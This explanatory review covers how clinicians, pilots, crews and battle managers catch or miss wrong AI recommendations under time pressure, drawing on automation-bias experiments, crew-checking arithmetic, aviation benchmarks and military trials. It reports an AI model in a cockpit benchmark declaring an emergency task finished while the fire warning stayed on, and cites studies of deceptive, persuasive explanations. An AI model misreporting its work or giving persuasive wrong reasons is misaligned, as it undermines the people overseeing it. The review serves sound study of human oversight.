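When a recommendation appeared in time, the agreement rate was 65% and the detection rate 51%, which gives a sensitivity d' of only about 0.4. But these rates overstate the recommendations' influence. Of the 34 wrong answers that matched a wrong recommendation, participants had chosen 26 before it appeared. Participants switched from the right answer to the wrong one in only two decisions. Right recommendations also changed few answers. When one appeared after the participant had chosen the wrong answer, the participant kept that answer in 51 of 66 decisions.

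The screen of findings worked as a kind of explanation. One physician who helped with the design said it offered a way to "peek under the hood of the model". The findings could be accurate even when the recommendation was wrong, as in the cases Kayser and colleagues call misleading. But nobody saw a recommendation without them, so the experiment cannot show whether the findings made wrong advice more convincing.

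### Text and pictures beside a chest X-ray

Two studies of chest X-rays varied the explanation but not the time available. Both predate current models, but their findings about how clinicians respond to an error may still hold.

Kayser and colleagues showed 80 X-rays to each of 85 doctors and medical students. Each X-ray came with a suggested finding, which was right 70% of the time. Participants saw only the suggestion for a quarter of the images. For the rest, they also saw a short text, a heat map highlighting parts of the image, or both.

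Text explanations made people more willing to agree with the suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, they did 6.2 percentage points worse with text alone than with a heat map alone, and 7.3 points worse than with both. Text did the most harm when its statements were largely accurate but the suggestion was wrong. People then agreed with the suggestion about 10 percentage points more often than they did with no explanation. Being more willing to agree helped when the suggestion was right but the explanation was poor, and across all the images the gains and losses cancelled out. As in the worked example of the ferry crew, text seems to have made people accept advice more readily without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

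Participants still liked the text best. On average, they estimated that the model with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate. When good explanations accompanied right suggestions and poor ones accompanied wrong suggestions, participants were right 7.1 percentage points more often with text and a heat map than with text alone. They took 43 seconds per image with both, compared with 36 with no explanation.

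Heat maps did little to help clinicians notice faulty models in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a 2023 study by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues in the medical journal JAMA. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to identify the cause of acute respiratory failure in written cases with X-rays. The researchers deliberately biased some of the models, for example by making one favour pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. The heat maps for these models highlighted irrelevant parts of the image, which could have warned the clinicians.

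Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. An ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when it came with heat maps. A biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with heat maps. The heat maps may have prevented a little of the harm, but a difference of about two points could easily be due to chance.

Participants in Kayser and colleagues' study got more help from poor heat maps. This may be because the researchers asked them after each image how useful the explanation had been, partly to make them engage with it. Clinicians in an emergency don't get this prompt.

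### What a time limit changes

In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) tested the same experts with and without a time limit. They asked 28 pathology specialists, more than half of them with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The specialists first worked alone. Two weeks later, they rated the same images with an AI's estimate and examples of the cells it had detected beside each one. For half of the images, a ten-second timer ran and the picture blurred after 7.5 seconds, though they could still answer late.

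The researchers measured reliance by how far each person moved towards the AI's estimate:

reliance = |final − first| ÷ (|final − first| + |final − AI|)

Suppose a pathologist's first estimate is 40% and the AI's is 60%. A final estimate of 40% gives a reliance of 0, one of 50% gives 0.5, and one of 60% gives 1. Average reliance was 0.49 without the timer and 0.55 with it. In this example, that difference would raise the final estimate from 49.8% to 51%. The effect is small but unlikely to be due to chance.

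The measure counts movement towards the AI whether the AI was right or wrong, so a higher value is not necessarily overreliance. If the AI's estimates were better than the pathologists' own, moving closer to them would have improved the result. The measure also counts any change from the first estimate as reliance, so a pathologist who went from 40% to 30%, away from the AI, would still score 0.25.

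Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, examined right and wrong AI advice separately. They recruited 302 people online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task at which people do little better than chance. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. One group saw no explanation, a second saw highlighted words, and a third saw a ChatGPT-written justification of whichever answer the AI had given. In one of three rounds, participants earned a bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds.

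Under the time limit, people who saw ChatGPT's explanations corrected fewer of their own mistakes when the AI was right and gave up more right answers when it was wrong. Without the limit, the same explanations had helped people correct mistakes and keep right answers. The limit mainly made people who saw no explanation less likely to reject wrong advice.

Hurried participants who saw ChatGPT's explanations seem to have become worse at telling good advice from bad. Haduong and Smith conclude that hurried participants relied more on the AI, and one participant reported doing so. But greater reliance alone would also have led people to accept more right advice, and those with ChatGPT's explanations accepted less. The evidence for an effect on the use of wrong advice is firmer, since an analysis of all the groups together found no clear effect on the use of right advice.

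Participants took about 20 seconds on average in the timed round, so they hurried more than the time limit required. In another round, they lost money for each wrong answer. They spent 40% longer on their first answer, but their accuracy hardly changed, so the financial stakes alone did not cause the harm that the time limit did.

The effect of time also depends on whether people see the AI's answer before or after forming their own. Mastrianni and colleagues summarise three experiments on this with lay participants. In Rastogi and colleagues (2022), participants saw the AI's prediction first, and those with more time were more likely to move far enough away from a wrong one. In Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), participants answered first, and those with more time were more likely to switch to the AI's answer. More time therefore reduced reliance on the AI in the first experiment and increased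 it in the second, but in both, people with less time stayed closer to whichever answer came first.

Swaroop and colleagues (2024) compared showing advice first with showing it second in a task about choosing medicines. Under time pressure, people who saw the advice first answered faster, with similar accuracy. That favours showing advice first when time is short, but a hurried person may then find it harder to move away from wrong advice, as Rastogi and colleagues' participants did.

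### Four ways that haste can hide an error

A hurried person might miss a wrong recommendation because they read less, check less, hold on to a first idea, or look at the screen instead of the patient. These causes need different remedies. For example, a shorter explanation could help someone without time to read, but would do little for someone who has already decided.

The best evidence on reading comes from a task much longer than an emergency. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, had 393 people write an essay on whether a city should accept a company's settlement offer over polluted water. Participants had seven documents of varying reliability and either 10 or 30 minutes. Depending on their group, they could ask a GPT-4o chatbot about the documents during the first third of the task, during the last third, throughout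 or not at all.

Afterwards, participants summarised the documents from memory. With 10 minutes, all the groups remembered about two of the seven documents. With 30 minutes, people who had no chatbot remembered three, while those who had it throughout still remembered only two. Having little time and having a chatbot to summarise the documents each seem to have reduced how much people took in. The researchers scored the essays mainly for valid arguments and use of sources, and the results show why people might accept remembering less when time is short.

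| Average essay score | Chatbot at the start | Throughout | At the end | No chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3.80 | 3.49 | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| 30 minutes | 4.51 | 4.71 | 5.77 | 5.76 |

Early help from the chatbot tended to improve essays when people were short of time (10 minutes) and to weaken them when they had enough (30 minutes). This reversal was statistically significant, but most differences between individual groups were not. With 10 minutes, the only significant differences were between people who had the chatbot at the end and those who had it from the start. With 30 minutes, no differences between groups were significant.

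People with the chatbot also checked less. With 30 minutes, those who had it throughout consulted 2.4 documents while writing, compared with 3.6 for those without it. They correctly judged how trustworthy a document was 34% of the time, compared with 44%. This shows that a helpful tool can reduce checking. But these participants had ample time, and Zhi and colleagues planted no errors in the chatbot's answers, so the results don't show that people under time pressure miss more errors because they check less.

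Haduong and Smith's results fit the idea that hurried people check less, but the researchers recorded answers and times, not what people examined. Less checking is likely in an emergency because checking takes time. The trauma participants had about two minutes for each case, and in Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who opened a source took about a minute longer per question. Four of the 25 US ambulance crew members interviewed for *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) thought that using AI in the field could take too long, especially if they had to verify its answers.

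Among experts, the most direct evidence is for holding on to a first idea. In about half of the trauma decisions, participants chose an answer after hearing the ambulance report and vital signs but before hearing the physical examination findings. They changed their first answer in only 11% of decisions. But every case had a time limit, so the experiment cannot show that time pressure caused this. Cao and colleagues' result suggests that time pressure can have this effect, at least on lay people.

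Rosbach and colleagues expected time pressure to strengthen the same tendency, but found the opposite. When the pathologist and the AI both erred in the same direction, each extra percentage point between the pathologist's first estimate and the AI's left the final estimate 0.65 points further from the AI's without the timer, and 0.56 points further with it. Pathologists under time pressure therefore seem to have held on to their own view slightly less.

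The order in which people saw the answers may explain the conflict. The pathologists had made their first estimates two weeks earlier and may not have remembered them. When the timer ran, they saw the AI's number before forming a new opinion. The trauma participants usually chose their own answer before the recommendation appeared. People under pressure would then have stayed close to whichever answer came first, though neither study tested this.

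In ambulance work, the crew's first idea of what is wrong often comes from the dispatcher, and it can be badly wrong. Most of the people Hou and colleagues interviewed said that information changed as it passed from the caller to the crew. One had answered calls for abdominal pain and found patients in cardiac arrest. A tool that worked from the dispatcher's description would start with the same mistake, so its agreement would not be independent, just as the language model's advice about flaps was not independent before the flight-simulator crashes.

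*LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue* (Oveisi and Manjunatha, 2026) provides the evidence that a tool draws attention away from the scene. Oveisi and Manjunatha tracked the eyes of 13 people from Oklahoma State University as they searched a simulated building for victims on a computer screen. Each person played for up to 15 minutes without help and twice with a language model. Pressing a key brought up directions in a chat window and showed the victims' health for five seconds.

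With the model's help, participants looked less at the building and more at the chat window. They scored more points and rescued more victims per step, but did not rescue significantly more in total. The shift away from the building was about 60% smaller for the participants the researchers call experts, who had done better on tests of attention and visual search but were not rescue professionals. Oveisi and Manjunatha think the experts were checking the directions against the scene. The eye movements are consistent with that explanation but do not confirm it.

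The experiment shows that people's gaze moved, but not that this made them miss anything dangerous. The researchers did not plant any wrong directions or vary the time limit. The victims also lost health with each step the player took, not with each second, so stopping to read the chat did not harm them. A real patient can deteriorate while a clinician reads. Two of the ambulance workers raised this concern, and one did not want to be talking to a patient "while staring at my phone".

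Few experiments combine experts, a real time limit and wrong explanations. The trauma study had experts, a time limit and wrong recommendations, but no untimed cases for comparison and no deliberately misleading explanations. The pathology study varied the time but did not compare different explanations or count how often experts rejected a bad estimate. Haduong and Smith varied both the time and the explanation, but their participants were lay people judging hotel reviews. Participants in all three studies decided alone, whereas at Children's National Hospital in Washington, where the trauma cases came from, a surgical trainee and an emergency physician lead each resuscitation together.

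## Whether two crew members catch more than one

A second crew member may notice an error that the first misses, which is one reason airliners have two pilots. Psychologists began testing whether this works with automated advice long before language models could give any. In the 1990s, Linda Skitka of the University of Illinois at Chicago and Kathleen Mosier, working with NASA's Ames Research Center, studied automation bias, in which people rely on an automated cue instead of looking for and weighing other evidence. People with this bias may follow a wrong instruction even though other instruments contradict it (a commission error), or miss a problem because the automation did not announce it (an omission error).

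### A false engine fire

In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested professional pilots used to highly computerised cockpits. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes the best-known event in this research, a false engine fire warning on the alert display during a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators would also show a real fire.

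Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Some also remembered signs of fire that the simulator had never shown, which the researchers call phantom memory. Pilots could therefore report a check in a debriefing that nobody made.

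Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation, but careful pilots may be more inclined both to feel accountable and to check.

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students that measured how much of the problem came from the automation. The students did a simplified flying task, and half of them had an automated monitor that prompted them when an event needed a response. The monitor failed to announce six events. Students with the monitor missed 41% of those events, while students with only the gauges and a map missed 3%. The monitor also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 65% of them. But students with the monitor did better over the whole session, because most of its prompts were right.

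### Students and pilots in pairs

In *Automation bias and errors*, Skitka and colleagues (2000) then compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs on the same kind of task. The monitor again gave six wrong instructions and missed six events. Everyone knew that the gauges and the map were always accurate and the monitor was not, so they could catch every error by looking at another part of the screen. In each pair, the pilot pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot shared responsibility for watching the displays, but also did multiplication problems that stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

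The pairs did no better than the individuals. On average, participants followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions and missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events. If an individual follows 3.25 wrong instructions, a pair should follow only about 1.8, provided its members judge independently and act on any doubt either of them raises. An experiment of this size would probably have shown a difference that large, but it could have missed an improvement of half an error.

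The researchers also varied the training. They told some participants that they could verify the monitor's instructions against the gauges and map, and others that they must. A third group was also told to verify, but learned about automation bias and the errors it causes as well. This group followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.31 for those only told they must verify and 3.84 for those told they could. Only the explanation of automation bias made a significant difference, and it did not reduce missed events. Adding the word "Verify" to every prompt had no effect.

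Students lack a professional crew's training and habits, so Mosier and colleagues (2001) repeated the test with professional pilots in two-person crews in *Aircrews and automation bias*. Automation bias persisted, and so did the phantom memories of the engine fire. This time neither training about the bias nor prompts to verify had any effect. Pilots' performance depended mostly on how well they had done on an ordinary flight and on how important the event was.

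The 2001 experiment included no pilots flying alone, so the comparison with solo pilots relies on earlier studies. The experiment is good evidence that a second pilot does not eliminate automation bias, but weaker evidence that having one makes no difference. The automation in these experiments issued short messages without a written argument, so the results do not show how a crew would respond to a persuasive explanation.

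### The arithmetic of a second checker

Suppose each of the two engineers on the ferry has a 40% chance of catching a wrong recommendation, and the crew rejects it if either engineer objects. If their misses are independent, both miss it 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time, so at least one catches it 64% of the time.

Misses are rarely independent, because some errors are hard for everyone and crewmates often share the same training. The general formula is:

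chance that both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

Here m is the chance that one engineer misses the error, and r is the correlation between the two engineers' misses. With a correlation of 0.5, both miss the error 0.36 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 48% of the time, so the pair catches 52%. The second engineer then catches one in five of the errors that the first one misses, compared with two in five if their misses were independent. With a correlation of 1, the two always miss the same errors, so the pair catches 40%, the same as one engineer alone.

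Adding a second checker also increases false alarms. If each engineer wrongly rejects 10% of the good advice, a pair judging independently rejects 19% of it. The pair is still better at telling good advice from bad: its sensitivity d' is about 1.2, compared with 1.0 for one engineer. But part of its higher detection rate comes from being more willing to reject any advice, good or bad. If both engineers always make the same judgement, adding the second changes neither rate.

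### Less effort when someone else is checking

The calculation assumes that each engineer checks as carefully in a pair as alone. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey tested this in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016) with 36 people, nearly all students, who ran a simulated chemical plant. One of their three tasks was to check an automated system's diagnoses against the raw data. Some worked alone, while others believed that a partner sitting nearby was checking the same diagnoses. Partners could not see or talk to each other, and they knew that a check by either would count for both.

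| Who was checking | Diagnoses fully checked, of 144 |
|---|---|
| A person working alone | 112 (78%) |
| One member of a pair | 85 (59%) |
| At least one member of a pair | 125 (87%) |

People with a partner each checked about a quarter fewer diagnoses than people working alone. Psychologists call this tendency to put less effort into a shared task social loafing. Together, the two partners still checked slightly more diagnoses than one person did alone, but the difference could easily be due to chance. If they had worked independently and each checked as many as a person working alone, they would have covered about 137 diagnoses.

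Loafing matters more when misses are correlated. If each ferry engineer's chance of catching an error also fell by a quarter, from 40% to 30%, an independent pair would still catch 51% of errors. With a correlation of 0.5, the pair would catch about 40%, almost no more than one engineer working alone.

The automation in the experiment never failed, so Cymek and colleagues measured whether people checked it, not whether they detected failures. Members of a real crew can also talk to each other, so they can divide the checks or remind each other to make them. But talking can also spread one person's mistake to the other.

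### Two readers of the same explanation

Without an explanation, one of the ferry engineers might blame the rising temperature on the cooler because she has seen many foul, and the other might blame the pump because he heard a strange noise the day before. If both read that a slow rise points to a fouled cooler, they start with the same suspected cause and the same reason for suspecting it. Neither has read about the coolant pressure, because the explanation leaves it out. They may discuss the advice at length and agree that every statement in it is true, but their agreement adds little evidence because both rely on the same text.

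The explanation can therefore lower each engineer's chance of catching the error and make the engineers more likely to miss the same errors. The deceptive explanations in Danry and colleagues' experiment would probably have the first effect. The second is an inference, since none of the crew experiments measured it. An explanation with an obvious contradiction might instead improve detection, because both engineers could notice the contradiction.

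*The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026) examines how a shared wrong cue affects a team. Seventeen people wearing virtual-reality headsets identified objects from a simulated drone, with 2.5 seconds for each. An AI marked each object red for a target or blue for a non-target. The participants worked separately, and the researchers then combined their answers into simulated teams.

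| When the AI was wrong | Accuracy of one person | Accuracy of a simulated team of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, less accurate AI | 50.2% | 74.1% |
| Slow, more accurate AI | 61.1% | 100% |

Baker and colleagues attribute the difference between the teams to correlated errors. They think the fast AI's cue led people to the same wrong answer before they had judged the object themselves, while the slow AI gave them time to judge it first. But individual accuracy was also lower with the fast AI, which would reduce team accuracy even if errors were no more correlated. The method of combining answers matters too. In a simple majority vote, eight independent people who are each right 61.1% of the time would be right about 73% of the time, not 100%. The researchers weighted answers by response time, which probably accounts for much of the teams' success. A real crew has no such formula and has to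 settle disagreements by talking.

### Speaking up and being heard

If only one engineer notices the error, that engineer has to say so and persuade the other. The table shows how often the pair would reject the wrong recommendation, depending on how often a lone objector succeeds. It assumes the pair always rejects the recommendation when both engineers notice the error.

| How often a lone objector succeeds | Independent misses | Correlation of 0.5 | Identical judgement |
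|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 64% | 52% | 40% |
| Three times in four | 52% | 46% | 40% |
| Half the time | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| One time in four | 28% | 34% | 40% |

If a lone objector succeeds only half the time, the pair does no better than one engineer, however independent the two are. Below half, it does worse, because the crew overrules or never hears many objections that an engineer working alone would have acted on. A persuasive explanation makes the objector's task harder because it gives the colleague who accepts the advice a written argument and perhaps a citation, while the objector may have only a feeling that the pump sounds wrong.

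Airlines learned about this problem from accidents. *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, by Shively, Lachter and colleagues, describes how better engines and instruments made mechanical failures rarer, until most new accidents involved crew failures. In one, United Airlines flight 173 ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, in 1978 while the captain dealt with a landing-gear problem. The NTSB found that he had not responded properly to his crew members' remarks about fuel, and that they had not made their concern clear enough.

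In the 1980s, industry and government developed crew resource management, which trains crews to use all the information, equipment and people available to them. Early courses, which pilots did not much like, covered personality and leadership style. Later training concentrated on behaviour that instructors could observe in a simulator. The captain still makes the final decision, but crews learn to repeat a message back to the sender, to give and take advice without judgement, and to keep trying until a colleague has understood. They also learn to expect errors from everyone, which makes it less embarrassing to point one out.

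One technique, called verbalize, verify, monitor, applies directly to automated advice. A crew member states an action before taking it, a colleague confirms that it fits the team's goal, and both watch the result. On the ferry, one engineer would say "I'm reducing the port engine to half load", and the other would confirm this before the first engineer moved the lever. This is a good way to catch a hand on the wrong lever. It is less likely to catch a wrong diagnosis that both engineers have accepted, because they both intend to reduce the engine to half load.

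To catch that, one engineer needs evidence that does not come from the tool. The crew could agree before the voyage that one engineer reads the tool's advice while the other looks only at the instruments. The second engineer would report the temperature and coolant pressure, and say what he thinks is wrong, before hearing the recommendation. If he then agrees with the tool, his agreement is some independent evidence that the tool is right. Asking him an open question such as "What do you see?" avoids suggesting an answer, as it does when questioning the tool. The drawback of dividing the work is that only one person reads the explanation and can spot a flaw in its logic.

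In an older comparison of checklists reported by Aviation Today, 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots with paper checklists. This is consistent with the idea that looking at the instruments directly helps, since pilots with paper may have had to examine the engine's condition more closely themselves. The equipment could also have affected crews' decisions in other ways.

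Training in crew resource management does not guarantee that crews will question a computer's advice. Major airlines had introduced such courses in the 1990s, so many of the professional pilots in the 2001 experiment had probably taken one, yet the pilots still showed automation bias. Those courses mainly taught pilots to question each other. Shively and colleagues want to extend the training to automated systems, which they think crews should treat as teammates.

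### Groups with newer AI tools

Experiments with newer AI models have mostly used groups of lay people instead of trained crews. *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared groups with individuals who used an AI model to judge whether defendants would reoffend. Groups relied on the AI more than individuals did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. They were more confident than individuals when they overruled a wrong recommendation, and their accuracy varied less across kinds of defendant. Because the groups relied more on both right and wrong advice, the results suggest that they had a lower threshold for accepting it, like the ferry crew in the worked example after it began to see explanations.

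Results may differ in real organisations. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, tested an algorithm that advised teams of staff. The researchers think deciding in teams may have helped the algorithm succeed, but they could not directly compare teams with individuals.

How a second person becomes involved may also matter. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2023) studied people who could ask for a peer's opinion on an AI recommendation. When people decided for themselves when to ask, asking seemed to reduce their overreliance on the AI, in some cases without making them reject more of its good advice. People who ask probably already have doubts, so being able to ask would not have helped the pilots who shut down the engine unless the false message had made them doubtful enough to do so.

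An AI devil's advocate can raise doubts when nobody in the group has any. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024), Chiang, Lu and colleagues added a language model that argued against either the AI's recommendation or the group's majority view. The versions that argued against the recommendation showed some potential to improve the groups' reliance on the AI. However, if an advocate objects to every recommendation, its objections don't indicate which ones are wrong. It can help by prompting people to recheck the evidence, but it can also persuade them to reject good advice.

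A devil's advocate might also make it easier for a junior crew member to speak up. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) describes a language model that argued against the prevailing opinion in groups with junior members. One junior member felt less isolated, saying "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". But the effect on decisions was subtle, and another doubted that it justified the extra mental effort. In an emergency, a crew would have even less attention for another argument.

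With current tools, each member of a team can also consult an AI privately, so their colleagues may never see the advice. *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI. The AI Worked* (Sankaran and Banerjee, 2026) describes a trial at Microsoft with twelve AI researchers in three teams of four. Each team had 100 minutes to produce a research paper with tools such as Claude and ChatGPT, while a silent observer recorded what the team did with the AI's output.

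The observers logged 33 interactions with AI. Teams accepted one output as it was and modified five. The observers recorded no rejections, and no decision for the other 27. Sankaran and Banerjee point out that people may have judged those outputs privately, or the observers may have been too busy to record the decision. But participants complained that they had no time to take in what the AI produced, and two teams described having "plowed ahead instead of vetting". One team responded by refusing to use AI to design its experiment.

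Private use could make errors more independent, because teammates who ask different questions may get different answers. It could also remove the second check if each person assumes that whoever got an answer has verified it. In one team, a summary from Claude was hard for the other members to understand because it was full of unexplained acronyms. The trial had no comparison group without AI and did not score the papers, so it cannot show how many errors the teams missed or whether AI made them miss more.

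None of these experiments gave a full, trained crew false explanations from a current language model, and such a study may not exist. The 2001 experiment used professional crews but gave them only brief automated messages, while the groups that worked with language models were not crews with assigned roles in an emergency.

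## How AI assistants are tested for crews

Developers and air forces test AI assistants before crews rely on them, but they rarely test whether people catch the assistants' mistakes. Some tests involve only the model. Others give the assistant to pilots or battle managers and record their speed, workload or opinions.

### What a model knows about aviation

The simplest test is a quiz. *Pre-Flight* (Brooker and Hughes, 2026) tested 44 language models on 300 multiple-choice questions, about half on airport ground operations and most of the rest on international and US regulations. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scored 82.7%. In an informal quiz at a conference, a small, self-selected group of aviation professionals scored about 95% on some of the questions.

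One question was about where a ground crew must place safety cones around a parked aircraft. Nearly all the models chose a cone at each wingtip, which is common practice, but the airport manual requires only one cone, under the tail. The wrong flap advice in the flight-simulator experiment was a similar error.

Brooker and Hughes also found mistakes in their own answer key. On two questions about US regulations, nearly all the models rejected the official answer, and they were right. The same problem could spoil an experiment with crews. If a recommendation that the experimenters consider wrong is reasonable, crews who follow it will count as failures.

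The quiz excludes safety-critical work by design. It also measures whether a model can pick the right answer from four or five options, which is easier than deciding what to do in an emergency.

### What a model does in a simulated cockpit

*AeroCopilotBench*, from researchers at Beihang University, tested 12 models on handling aircraft emergencies. The model plays the pilot who monitors the systems while a captain flies. It reads instruments and sets switches by sending commands to a simulator. The 73 tasks cover 12 types of emergency in two aircraft, the single-engine Cessna 172S and the twin-engine Piper PA-44. Some conditions in the simulator, such as whether a fire is still burning, change only if the model takes the right steps.

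The researchers drew 259 safety checks from the aircraft handbooks. A run succeeds only if the model reaches every goal and never breaks a safety rule. Breaking a rule fails the run even if the model later corrects the mistake. Each model tried every task three times. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol did best, with 72.6% of runs successful, but it succeeded on all three attempts in only 53.4% of tasks. The weakest model succeeded in 12.3% of runs. In two thirds of the failed runs, the model achieved the most important goals but left something else undone.

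The researchers read 557 failed runs by four of the models. In 39% of them, the model gave a reason for an action that conflicted with the handbook. When an engine caught fire on the Piper, three of the four models closed its cowl flap, a panel that lets cooling air out of the engine compartment. One model's stated reason was that this would starve the fire of oxygen, but the handbook procedure is to open the flap. In an electrical fire on the Cessna, a model left the standby battery connected on the reasoning that this was right for normal operation. When the fire warning stayed on, the model's reasoning was that the light might only need a reset. It opened the cabin vents, restored the power and declared the task finished.

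Mistakes with a stated reason may also persist as models improve. The researchers counted every missed goal and broken safety rule in these runs. Failures without a stated reason fell from 526 for the weakest of the four models to 114 for the strongest. Failures with a stated reason stayed between 117 and 164, and made up more than half of the strongest model's total. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but if this one holds more widely, better tools will make fewer mistakes, and a larger share of them will come with a reason that could persuade a crew.

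The models had no emergency procedures or checklist to consult, so a tool that could search the handbook might do better. The results still show that a quiz is a poor substitute for testing how a model acts. Six of the models scored between 74% and 89% on 1,200 aviation questions but succeeded in 12% to 59% of cockpit runs. Two models with similar quiz scores succeeded in 19% and 46% of runs.

Both benchmarks estimate how often a model is wrong, but neither involves a person who could accept or reject its advice. The harm also depends on how many errors the crew catches. Suppose one tool is wrong 30% of the time and its crew catches 80% of the errors, so the crew follows wrong advice in 6% of cases. Suppose another is wrong only 10% of the time, but its explanations are so convincing that the crew catches just 30% of the errors and follows wrong advice in 7% of cases. The second tool would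 score better on any benchmark of this kind, yet it would lead to slightly more wrong actions.

### Trials with pilots

Trials with people could measure whether crews detect misleading explanations, but those with published details have mostly examined other questions. *LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that a Stanford team built for an Airbus A320neo in a flight simulator. When a warning appears or the pilot asks a question, software sends GPT-4o the flight data, the aircraft's warning messages, the weather, details of nearby airports and the ten most relevant passages from the manuals. The model then writes short advice.

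Three professional pilots tried the assistant in two emergencies. In one, the fuel in the two wing tanks became unbalanced on a flight between Miami and San Francisco, and the assistant identified a possible leak and ranked airports for a diversion. In the other, two hydraulic pumps failed just before landing at Seattle in poor weather, and the assistant advised the pilot to continue. The pilots liked the advice about airports and wanted to speak to the assistant instead of typing. Those who followed its instructions resolved the situation faster, but people who follow advice without checking it are usually fast even when the advice is wrong.

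The same laboratory then tested in flight an iPad assistant that searched checklists and manuals. Hickman reports in *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots* that 24 pilots from the US Air Force Test Pilot School flew a Learjet 25 through two scenarios, with and without the assistant. The researchers wanted to know how it affected workload, decisions and the diagnosis of confusing faults. They were still analysing the results in January 2026 and do not appear to have published them since.

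The Learjet team worked to reduce false output, which makes sense for a tool in a real aircraft, but a tool that makes few mistakes gives researchers few chances to see whether pilots catch them. Measuring detection would require giving pilots deliberately wrong advice, and Hickman does not mention any. One test pilot said the flights showed him what information pilots trusted and what they asked next. A record of those questions could at least show how often pilots checked an answer.

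European trials have had similar aims. In May 2025, four test pilots made four flights near Gorizia, Italy, in a light aircraft with a digital co-pilot from the DARWIN project. According to the German Aerospace Center's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted* (2025), the pilots acted out medical emergencies. The system gave alerts and took over tasks when a pilot pretended to be drowsy, and it started an emergency landing procedure when a pilot pretended to be incapacitated. This tested whether the system would step in, not whether a pilot would notice bad advice.

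*Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, from the European Commission's research news service CORDIS, describes a larger trial held in a cockpit simulator in September and October 2025. In it, 21 commercial pilots handled three phases of flight with and without an assistant from the JARVIS project. The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes, recorded their strategic decisions and asked how far they trusted the system. They were still evaluating the data when CORDIS published the article. Eye tracking could show whether pilots looked at other instruments after receiving advice, although a pilot can look at a gauge without realising what it means.

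Both European projects are preparing for flights with fewer pilots. Researchers in the JARVIS trial want to learn how far an assistant could support one pilot flying alone for part or all of a flight. Removing the second pilot would also remove a chance to catch the assistant's mistakes, so knowing how often a lone pilot catches them would matter more.

Some early trials are too small to reveal much about people. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) reports a pilot study with four air force image analysts. They took a ten-question knowledge test and rated their workload after preparing a report by hand. The workload ratings were a baseline for a later comparison with AI-assisted work.

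### Machine-made battle plans

The US Air Force tests AI tools with working crews in its DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) experiments. The crews are battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* (2025), the battle managers first work through a simulated scenario with their usual tools. Software teams then have two weeks to build AI tools, which the battle managers try in similar scenarios.

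In the second experiment, DASH 2 (July 2025), the tools recommended weapons for particular targets. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) describes the software as about as accurate as people. It gives a percentage for only one tool, whose recommendations were valid about 70% of the time. A single correction would have raised this above 90%.

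About three in ten of that tool's recommendations were therefore unworkable. Two tools each produced more than 6,000 options for about 20 problems in an hour. The department does not specify whether the 70% tool was one of those two, but if it was, it produced around 1,800 unworkable options. A crew that tried to check 6,000 options in an hour would have 0.6 seconds for each. The tools ranked their options, so a crew could concentrate on the first few, but the department does not report what share of those were valid.

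In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude, who worked with the team behind the experiments, described the errors as subtle. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* reports his example of a tool that proposed infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather. The tools often gave reasons for their rankings, which made battle managers more confident, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). A tool might correctly explain that the infrared weapon was close and available without mentioning the clouds. None of these accounts reports whether the battle managers were just as confident about unworkable options.

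In DASH 3, later in 2025, US, Canadian and British crews and AI tools planned whole courses of action, such as moving aircraft to another base. Henley reports in the official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, that 97% of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48% of the plans people made without AI. Henley does not give rates for the other tools or say how many plans each percentage is based on.

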